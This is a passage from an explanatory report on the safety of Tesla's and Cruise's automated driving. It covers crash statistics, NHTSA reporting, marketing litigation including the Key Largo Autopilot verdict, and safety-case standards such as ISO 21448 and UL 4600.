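FSD with an attentive driver may therefore be somewhat safer than the same car without it. Koopman thinks that a proper comparison might equally find it more dangerous, and that we can't conclude anything useful from Tesla's public report. That was reasonable for the November 2025 figures but seems too harsh for the European ones. If FSD were really more dangerous, it would have to have been used in considerably easier conditions to look safer on every type of road.

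Some of Tesla's other evidence is much weaker. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles on FSD in eight European countries without a major or minor collision "due to" the system's performance. By Tesla's own estimate of the average American crash rate, a driver with a similar share of highway miles would average about one major collision over that distance and have a 37% chance of having none. The drivers were also trained staff, and the phrase "due to" excludes any collision that Tesla blamed on somebody else.

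None of these figures measures the software alone, because drivers prevented some of the collisions. Former employees who labelled video for Tesla told Reuters they had seen drivers take over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk, though Reuters did not see the videos. They also described screens showing the miles between driver interventions, a number that one of them said went "up and down like the stock market". The miles between interventions would be more useful than a collision rate for deciding whether FSD can drive unsupervised.

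Tesla also says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. Researchers told Reuters that this assumes FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and really are seven times safer.

Critics can also misread a trend if they overlook changes in where the cars are driven. Motorhead reports that Tesla's miles per collision have fallen, and that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD's mileage between the reports of November 2025 and October 2026. At the collision rates in Tesla's national baselines, that shift would shorten the distance between major collisions by about 6% even if the software had not changed.

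### Waymo's comparisons

Waymo has shown that a company can make better crash comparisons. According to Reuters, Waymo's researchers compare driverless cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjust for the roads and neighbourhoods the cars drive in, and count the same outcome for both, such as an air-bag deployment or a serious injury. They acknowledge weaknesses in their data and publish in peer-reviewed journals. Because nobody sits at the wheel of Waymo's driverless cars, the results also come much closer to measuring the automated system.

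Gioino reports that after 127 million miles, Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the company's latest, higher figure. Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026) reports that a new study found the largest reduction in Phoenix, which is a good reason to use local baselines.

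The senators cite a January 2026 article by the transport writer David Zipper, whose title states that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo's own staff do much of the research, and the senators note that NHTSA does not require any company to have its safety statistics independently verified. The human crash rates used for comparison also depend on estimates of how many crashes go unreported. Zipper's doubt is justified for deaths, since 200 million miles are too few to settle the question, but the reductions of 80% or more in injuries leave a wide margin for error.

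Waymo's record cannot stand in for Tesla's, because the two companies use different sensors, software and methods of supervision.

### What the federal crash reports lack

Researchers cannot repeat Waymo's method with Tesla's reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, more than in any earlier month. But according to 苏, Tesla had 67% more FSD subscribers in the third quarter than a year before, so one would expect a record number of crashes even if the system were slowly improving.

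Comparing manufacturers is also difficult. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) calculates that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but concedes that its customers probably also drive the most miles with such systems. Tesla's cars often report crashes automatically, while most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned during its Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers to report them. A company that learns of fewer crashes will file fewer reports and look safer, although NHTSA does not think this explains the whole difference between Tesla and other makers.

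The order also covers only crashes. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything, blocks a fire engine or narrowly misses a child does not appear in the data. Markey and Blumenthal want companies to report such incidents, along with mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. Reports of near misses would be especially useful for a small fleet, because near misses are more common than crashes and can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. But they are harder to define, and a company that looked for them diligently would appear less safe than one that did not, a problem that crash reports already have.

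Tesla also withholds most of the information that would help outsiders interpret the driver-assistance crash reports it does file. Lambert found that it had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them, as well as the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla has released narratives for its robotaxi crashes, but without similar ones for crashes involving Autopilot or FSD, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell what happened in most of them.

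According to the senators' summary, NHTSA responds that the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects, not for comparing companies. That defence is sound for NHTSA's own purposes, since it found the Autopilot defect without a reliable crash rate. But companies also use crash rates to persuade the public, and when Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission.

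NHTSA can demand mileage data from companies, and has done so with both Cruise and Tesla. Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency to say by 6 July 2026 whether it had ever checked Tesla's safety statistics, and no reply appears to be public.

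## Marketing claims in court, before regulators and in surveys

Besides safety statistics, Tesla has used product names, a promotional video and Musk's forecasts to tell buyers what its software can do. A claim can contribute to a crash only if a driver comes across it, believes it and drives less carefully as a result. Regulators and courts have examined the claims closely, but there is much less evidence about their effect on drivers.

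### What Tesla said and what its cars could do

The table lists Tesla's statements alongside the system its customers had at the time, which was always Level 2. The first four statements appear in *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), issued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. The last comes from *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025).

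| Date | Statement | What customers had |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Musk was confident that the car's radar would detect anything large or dense, even a truck crossing the road, and start braking | Autopilot; in 2019 a Tesla using it drove under a crossing truck at Delray Beach |
| October 2016 | A Tesla video stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" | Autopilot; the first customers got a test version of FSD for city streets in October 2020 |
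| 2017 | Musk said that in about two years owners could sleep while their cars drove | Autopilot, with warnings to hold the wheel |
| April 2019 | Musk would be "shocked" if human intervention did not make driving less safe by the next year | Autopilot; the manual required "a fully attentive driver" |
| From May 2021 | Tesla's website described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | Autopilot, and for some customers a test version of FSD, both needing supervision |

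Tesla staged parts of the 2016 video, and one of its cars crashed during the filming.

Musk's statements of 2017 and 2019 were badly wrong forecasts, but a careful listener could tell that they were about future cars. His 2016 statement about braking described cars already on sale. It may have been more dangerous, because a driver who knows that the car cannot drive itself may still count on it to stop for an obstacle.

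The court summarizes Musk's 2019 statement as a claim that Autopilot did not require driver monitoring. This is somewhat unfair to him, because in the words the court quotes, he expected the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least six months.

### What the surveys measured

In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without telling them who made each one. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called Autopilot. For each of the other names, which included Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist, the share was at most 33%. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

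That gap is too wide to be chance in a sample of this size. But Autopilot was already famous, so some respondents probably relied on what they had heard about Teslas as well as on the name. Most respondents had never used the system, whereas owners can also learn about it from sources such as the manual and their own experience.

In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany about possible confusion over Autopilot, 47 of the 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Allowing for sampling error, the share is between about 5% and 9%. The Key Largo plaintiffs cited this as evidence of confusion, while Tesla could reply that 93% did not make the mistake. Both readings are fair, but the question would not have identified drivers who merely expected the car to rescue them.

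In a later IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, published in 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving. Autopilot would probably have ranked first if the name were the main influence. Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel, and that may well matter more than the name General Motors gave it.

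All three surveys measured beliefs or what people said about themselves, not how they drove. The Volvo field study recorded driving but could not isolate the effect of what drivers had been told about the system. The surveys make it likely that the name Autopilot raised expectations among people who did not know the system, but whether the name made owners drive less carefully has not been measured.

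### The California DMV case

In November 2023 the California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to the website's description of trips that require no action by the driver. It alleged that Tesla had advertised features "tantamount to autonomous driving capability" in cars that could not drive autonomously.

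An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. The judge found that the name followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026) and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence, so Tesla's Californian factory was never going to close. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot", after which the company would lose its dealer licence for 30 days. (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported a 90-day delay before any suspension, to allow time for an appeal or compliance.)

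The California DMV announced on 17 February, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", so it kept that name and never served a suspension.

Tesla also sued, asking the Superior Court of California to overturn the decision, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. ArcaMax reports that the company wants to regain the right to use both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". No ruling on the suit appears to be public.

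Tesla argued in a 13 February filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it did not make the car autonomous. Tesla also said that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

The lack of consumer witnesses matters more for some charges than for others. A survey isn't needed to show that "no action required" was a poor description of a system that required constant supervision, even if Tesla can point out that the full sentence said what the system was "designed to be able" to do. The name "Autopilot" is more debatable. Pilots supervise the autopilot in an aircraft, so a well-informed buyer could take the name literally and still understand that the driver must supervise the system. Evidence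 of what ordinary buyers thought would have helped with the charge about the name.

The DMV charged Tesla over the statements themselves, so it did not have to connect them to any crash. Its decision is good evidence that Tesla's marketing overstated what the cars could do, but not that the marketing made anyone drive worse.

Tesla has since gone further in Europe, where its websites began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports this change and notes that the American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Although the two names cover closely related software, a difference in crashes or attention could not be attributed to the name, because the version that the Dutch authority approved is also more restrictive than the American one and drivers there have to pass a quiz.

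### Buyers who paid for self-driving

A group of California customers is suing Tesla for financial losses rather than injuries. They say they paid extra for self-driving software because Tesla misrepresented what their cars' hardware could do. Tesla's website had claimed since October 2016 that its new cars contained the hardware needed for full self-driving.

In 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let thousands of buyers sue Tesla in class actions because they had probably been exposed to the website's claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out her order on 16 October 2026. The appeals judges thought the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The buyers have asked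 the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

In the Key Largo case, Tesla stated, and the plaintiffs did not dispute, that the driver's 2019 Model S came with an Autopilot package that lacked hardware compatible with future self-driving software. This seems to mean that a car sold more than two years after the website's promise began did not meet it, but the wording is loose and may refer to options the driver had not bought.

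### The Key Largo crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road, a few miles from his home in the Florida Keys. The road is a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road with no central divider. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still switch it on there, with the software only capping the speed at 45 mph.

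McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph, which overrode the cap but left the automated steering on. A little over a minute before the crash, the display showed him a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

Then McGee dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at his speed. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot showed a visual alert and shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, but no reason for the shutoff was recorded.

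The Model S ran through the junction and hit the side of the Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God."

He had stopped paying attention before. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks out a driver who ignores its warnings. He often got round the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and carrying on. On his last trip he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

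Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought that the 2023 recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because Tesla would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot by then. This is plausible, because he had 23 strikeouts and the remedy suspends repeat offenders for a week. Tesla was already recording his strikeouts in 2019 but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

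### What the driver believed

McGee's testimony is an unusually detailed account of one customer's expectations, and it supports both sides. He said he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or lights, and that watching for them was his job. But he also said he had believed Autopilot would help him avoid collisions and that "if there was a parked car, it would stop".

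These beliefs are compatible, because many people who would never sleep at the wheel might reach for a phone if they thought the car could drive safely without them for a few seconds. The test-track experiments on over-trust had similar results.

However, the link to Tesla's marketing is weak. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the 2016 video or heard Musk's forecasts, and he did not think that anything Musk said had affected his decision to buy. He had formed his ideas from information about the car and had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one in which Tesla's drivers kept their hands off the wheel. That might have given him a false impression, but so could three months of driving with Autopilot.

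Cummings argued that McGee was complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do. She conceded that she had no scientific study or data to support the opinion that the name confused users. The 2019 IIHS survey would have provided some, but only on the general public's beliefs. She also accepted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have picked up his phone without Autopilot.

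### Tesla's defence and the plaintiffs' answer

After losing at trial, Tesla (2025) moved to overturn the verdict. It called McGee "reckless in the extreme" and argued that he alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla said any other car would also have kept going.

Tesla also relied on its warnings. Before first using Autosteer, an owner had to enable it on the touchscreen with the car parked. Each time a driver switched it on, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual also had several pages on Autosteer's limits. In Tesla's view, a driver who has accepted these terms and then ignores them cannot blame the manufacturer.

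Tesla objected to the jury hearing Musk's statements, arguing that they concerned what cars would do in the future. The law generally gives a company more freedom to make predictions or vague boasts than to misstate facts about a product on sale. That protection is reasonable for the forecast about sleeping but poorly suited to Musk's 2016 assurance about braking, which concerned the radar already in the cars.

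Critics usually reply that a correct warning in one place does not cancel a misleading impression created by everything else. Drivers see the name far more often than the manual, and NHTSA had objected to the name itself. The warnings also cover less than they seem to, since a driver told to keep their hands on the wheel has not been warned that the car may fail to brake for a parked vehicle it has detected.

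Tesla has a good reply in this case, because the display showed McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake. But the message was silent and appeared more than a minute earlier, and the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking, a separate function.

The car's behaviour was better evidence for the plaintiffs than Tesla's advertising. Tesla's manual ruled out Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road, but its software allowed drivers to use it there. The lockout was supposed to last for the rest of the trip, but drivers could end it by stopping at the roadside. Over three months, McGee had learned that he could disregard Tesla's instructions with very little consequence, and he had not needed an advertisement to learn it. The plaintiffs argued that his carelessness was therefore foreseeable and that manufacturers have a duty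 to guard against foreseeable carelessness.

Tesla also maintained that no car built in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its expert tested other makers' cars, and the judge admitted the night-time tests, run at about 60 mph, but excluded daylight tests at 25 mph as too different from the crash. An obvious weakness of the admitted tests is that the expert switched off the cars' driver-assistance systems. Tesla justified this by saying that McGee had overridden Autopilot, but whether he had was one of the questions the jury had to decide. The tests also don't address the complaints that Autopilot was available on that road and that its lockout was so easy to clear.

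### The verdict of August 2025

The jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owes its 33% share, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with both families separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

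In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would make manufacturers liable for leaving out features that are not industry standard. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants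 the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

Most of what Tesla would owe depends on the punitive award. The table shows the amount under the reductions Tesla has requested, if the finding of liability stands.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
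|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's award | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of compensation | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to that share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages, and the harm valued at $69 million | $22.8 million | None | $22.8 million |

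The court could also order a new trial or enter judgment for Tesla. A reduction in punitive damages would be a legal ruling about punishment and would not change the jury's view of Autopilot.

### What the jury had to decide

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. The jury therefore had to find only that Autopilot was probably defective and that the defect had probably contributed substantially to the injuries, even if it was not the main cause. For punitive damages, Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life that its courts have compared to manslaughter. Tesla's strongest argument on appeal is that the plaintiffs did not prove this.

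Florida has two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any use the maker could reasonably foresee. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Both involve a value judgement about what buyers are entitled to, which measurement can't settle.

The plaintiffs told the jury that Tesla should have designed the car to block Autopilot on that road, monitor McGee more effectively, or brake for an obstacle outside its lane. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn him adequately. Tesla says it deserves a new trial if even one of these theories lacked support. That argument matters only because the verdict does not show which theories the jury accepted.

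The case originally included a claim of negligent misrepresentation, the one closest to false advertising, but the verdict concerned defective design and failure to warn. Citing it as proof that Tesla's marketing killed someone therefore goes beyond what the jury decided. The jurors heard about the marketing and may have been influenced by it, but they could have reached the same verdict if the system had had a plainer name.

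The 33% is also not a scientific estimate. The jurors had no comparison group and no way to test what would have happened without Autopilot, and experts on the plaintiffs' side admitted that McGee might have crashed anyway. Another jury could have heard the same evidence and chosen 10% or 50%. Judge Bloom upheld the result on the standard that reasonable jurors could have reached it, which is much easier to meet than showing that they were right.

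The trial had an advantage over the survey research because lawyers for both sides could question witnesses under oath about a real driver, his car's records and his habits. This produced good evidence about how he used Autopilot, but almost none about how many other drivers used it the same way.

### Cases that Tesla won or settled

In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the jury found that Tesla was not to blame; the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, which describes the verdict. The Key Largo case was the first such case in which the victim was outside the car. That may have affected the outcome, because a bystander has not agreed to any warnings and cannot be accused of misusing the system.

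Tesla also won a ruling in 2025 over the Delray Beach crash, when a Florida appeals court held that the evidence did not meet the state's standard for punitive damages. Tesla calls the record in that case "materially identical" to the one in Benavides and argues that federal judges have to follow that ruling. The cases share a system, a state and a year, but McGee's 23 strikeouts are a reason to doubt that they are identical.

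Before the Miami trial, Fortune (2025) reported that jury trials over Tesla crashes were rare because courts often dismissed the suits or Tesla settled them. In 2024, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, the engineer who died at Mountain View, just before a trial was due to start. In September 2026, it settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

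A settlement establishes nothing about the design, since a company may pay because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial. The few verdicts therefore don't show how often Tesla would lose at trial. An early settlement can also keep evidence from the public. McGee's 23 strikeouts became known because the Key Largo case lasted long enough for an expert witness to report them and the judge to describe them in a published order.

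## What a safety case would have had to show

Regulators, courts and crash investigators mostly examined Cruise's and Tesla's designs after crashes had hurt people. In nuclear power and offshore oil, companies often have to argue in advance, in a safety case, that a system will be acceptably safe.

A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated setting, for instance that a robotaxi can pull over safely after a collision on a city street. The evidence consists of test results, driving records and analysis. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including the assumptions that have to hold. A thousand films of smooth pull-overs on empty streets, for example, would not show that pulling over is safe with an injured person nearby.

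Safety cases can fail. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had one when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. A safety case is useful only if somebody tries hard to prove it wrong, preferably somebody with no stake in the product's release.

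### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and the case as a whole

ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards a fault could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could keep control. Hazards with worse ratings require stricter design and testing. This process would probably not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because Exponent found no broken component.

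ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough, and from foreseeable misuse. Most of the failures at Cruise and Tesla were of these kinds. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limitation into a danger, such as low sun in front of a camera. They sort scenarios into known and unknown, and into safe and hazardous. They can design against known hazards but have to search for unknown ones with varied tests and supervised driving, and they can never prove that they have found them all.

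UL 4600, an American standard originated by Koopman and first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists the topics a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a crash rate or a driving test that a vehicle must pass. It also calls for companies to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether an assumption still holds once the vehicles are on the road. UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it fits robotaxis but not Autopilot or FSD, although the same method of reasoning works for both kinds of system.

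Federal law does not require companies to follow any of these standards.

### Cruise's claim that pulling over reduces risk

Cruise programmed its robotaxis to pull over after some collisions. The implied claim is that moving to the edge of the road reduces the risk to people, and the argument for it is sensible. Another driver can hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, and the stopped car may block an ambulance. Pulling over removes both dangers and adds no serious new one if the assumptions in the table hold.

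| Assumption | What happened on 2 October 2023 | Evidence Cruise needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The software classes the impact correctly | It took a frontal run-over for a side impact | Collisions with dummies in many positions, including just in front of the bumper, with a count of the errors |
| Nobody is under the car | The woman was under it, with her legs in view of a camera | A plan of the areas the sensors cannot see, and tests with dummies partly hidden by the car |
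| Help can wait, so the car may move before a person has looked | It moved after 0.05 seconds; remote staff connected within about five | Measurements of how long staff take to connect and understand the scene |
| The map shows correctly where the car may stop | It mislabelled the edge of the lane | Simulated collisions with deliberate map errors |

Cruise could have collected this evidence without foreseeing that a hit-and-run driver would throw a woman into the next lane, because people also end up under cars in ordinary accidents. Its engineers knew where the lidar was mounted, so they could have used a drawing to work out which parts of the road were hidden from it, and then put a dummy there.

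A rough comparison shows why the claim was too broad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 collisions with a possible pedestrian leaves a person trapped under the car, and that a car waiting half a minute for remote staff has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious second collision. If pulling over always seriously injures a trapped person, it is 50 times as likely as waiting to cause serious harm. After a minor collision between two cars with no pedestrians nearby, pulling over may well be the better choice.

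Cruise could therefore have made the narrower claim that pulling over reduces risk when the collision cannot have involved a person. Its software could already have applied that rule, because it treated anything smaller than a vehicle as a person when it assessed an impact.

Such a table is easy to write in hindsight. Cruise's staff dismissed a collision like this one as unrealistic even after it had happened, and the same people might have struck it from a safety case. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also notes that nobody outside the company knows whether Cruise had overlooked the risk or had identified and accepted it, because the published investigation left out Cruise's risk analysis. A more systematic search might have caught an oversight, but if Cruise had knowingly accepted the risk,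 probably only an outside reviewer would have objected.

Robotaxis have many minor contacts, and Cruise could have compared the software's estimate of where each one occurred with the video. Frequent errors in locating harmless bumps would have been a warning that the software might also get serious cases wrong. Run-overs are so rare that an indicator based on them would have come too late.

### Tesla's claim that an attentive driver will catch the errors

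Tesla argues that Autopilot and FSD are safe because an attentive driver will correct the software's mistakes. This assumes that drivers keep monitoring the system, have enough warning to intervene, and use it only where it is designed to work.

| Assumption | What contradicted it | Evidence that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel mean that the driver is watching | Mountain View, and 11 crashes at emergency or roadwork scenes in which the car had detected hands on the wheel | Eye tracking of ordinary drivers in trial cars, compared with the torque readings |
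| Warnings and lockouts restore the driver's attention | Williston; Culver City; Key Largo, where the driver had received 23 lockouts | Month-long trials that record what drivers do between warnings |
| Enough time remains once the error is apparent | FSD crashes in fog or glare with a last-moment alert or none | Timed track tests with obscured cameras and sudden steering errors |
| A driver who sees a hazard will act | Crash records seldom show where a driver was looking, but 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at on a test track | The same kind of experiment, before release |
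| Drivers use the system only where it works | Williston, Delray Beach and Key Largo | Logs from trial cars, matched with Tesla's own classification of roads |
| Drivers know which functions are on | 111 crashes after an accidental steering override | Simulator trials in which the steering cuts out and cruise control stays on |
| A driver who overrides the software makes the car safer | Katy, where the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor | Tests of what the car does after a pedal mistake |

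Much of this evidence would have been fairly easy to produce. Autopilot's original warnings came after a minute or more at highway speed, and it would have been enough to multiply that delay by the car's speed to get the distance it traveled before a warning.

ISO 26262 classes a hazard as normally controllable if at least 90% of drivers could avoid harm, and as simply controllable if at least 99% could. In the test-track experiment, 72% did. The comparison is loose because the standard covers malfunctions, but a company that wanted to rely on the driver would have needed better results.

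To put the claim in numbers, let *N* be the average number of miles between software errors that would cause a major collision if nobody intervened, and *c* the share of those errors that drivers catch. Leaving aside collisions with other causes, the car has a major collision every *N* / (1 − *c*) miles. To match a human record of one major collision per *M* miles, drivers have to catch at least 1 − *N*/*M* of the errors. By Tesla's estimates, *M* is about 868,000 miles for FSD's mix of roads. Drivers must then catch about 99.9% of the errors if the software makes one every 1,000 miles, or about 88% if it makes one every 100,000 miles.

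Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles for FSD, but that rate doesn't determine how often the system makes an error or how often drivers catch one. An error every 1,000 miles with drivers who catch 99.98% of them would produce that rate, and so would an error every million miles with drivers who catch 81%. Without a driver, the first system would crash a thousand times as often as the second. A safety case for supervised driving therefore needs both numbers, and one for robotaxis has to show that *N*, the miles between errors, is high enough on its own.

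The Williston crash in 2016 should have led Tesla to reconsider where people could use Autopilot. Tesla left it available on roads with cross traffic, and drivers using it crashed on such roads at Delray Beach and Key Largo in 2019. Under UL 4600's approach, a company that learns an assumption in its safety case is false has to fix the argument or restrict the product.

### Whether somebody else should approve the case first

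The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* reports a lack of consensus on how to evaluate automated driving technologies. Car and technology companies expect them to make driving safer in the near term, while safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy them.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer groups and insurers, has criticized the industry's preferred bill, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. The best reason for review before deployment is that the worst faults can be too rare to show up in a small fleet, then injure people regularly once the company expands. Pedestrians have not agreed to take that risk. The company also judges its own evidence while its investors expect growth. Learning after deployment can be slow. More than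 seven years passed between the Williston crash and the Autopilot recall.

On the other side are the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose chief executive, Jeff Farrah, wants clear national rules so that companies can expand, and politicians such as Gus Bilirakis. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quotes Bilirakis as saying that automation can save lives by reducing human error, which he blames for most crashes. (That does not establish that software makes fewer errors.)

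The better argument is that about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so holding back a system even slightly safer than human drivers leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled this in 2017. In most of their scenarios, releasing automated cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. If an agency had to approve every software update, cars could also be left with a known fault during the review. Cruise had an update ready within a month of the crash.

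Kalra and Groves's conclusion depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers, and a company would have to demonstrate this before anyone could rely on the conclusion. The number of lives lost by waiting also depends on the size of the fleet. At the national death rate, 100 million miles of human driving in a year would result in 1.26 deaths. If robotaxis were 20% safer, delaying that much driving by a year would lead to a quarter of a death more on average. For ten billion miles, it would lead to about 25 more deaths. Supporters of early deployment can reply that a delay at the start also postpones the day when the fleet is large, which is a fair objection to a review that takes years but a weaker one to a review of a few months.

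The history of the two companies complicates the case both for and against requiring approval before release. California had approved Cruise's driverless service in advance, and neither state agency found the flaw in the cars' pull-over maneuver. Tesla released Autopilot without any approval and was slow to learn from its crashes. An independent review would have been most useful when Cruise took the safety monitors out of its cars and when either company planned a large expansion. The reviewers would have had to examine the assumptions in the safety case, not just confirm that the company had filed the right documents. Updates that don't affect those assumptions could be released without waiting for a review.

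### What the rules required in December 2026

No federal rule required either company to write a safety case. The table shows how far each rule or proposal would have addressed the failures above.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Cruise's pull-over | Tesla's driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | In force | Only after the crash | Only after a crash |
| Federal tests of automated driving | NHTSA is drafting them | Yes, if they include a person close to or under the car | No |
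| SELF DRIVE Act | Not passed | Possibly, through its safety case | No |
| California's permits | In force | Officials approved Cruise, then suspended it | No |
| Texas's authorisation | In force | Unlikely, since companies vouch for themselves | No, only Tesla's robotaxis |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | In force in Europe, not in the United States | No | Yes, on monitoring and warnings |
| UN global regulation on automated driving | Approved, not American law | Possibly | No |

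NHTSA's crash reporting rules are now less demanding than its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which applied when Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. Cruise had to file its first report within a day, while companies now have five days. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises the decision to stop requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only trigger was a tow-away. A Tesla that drifts off the road after an accidental override and needs a tow truck may no longer appear in the data if no air bag fires and nobody goes to hospital.

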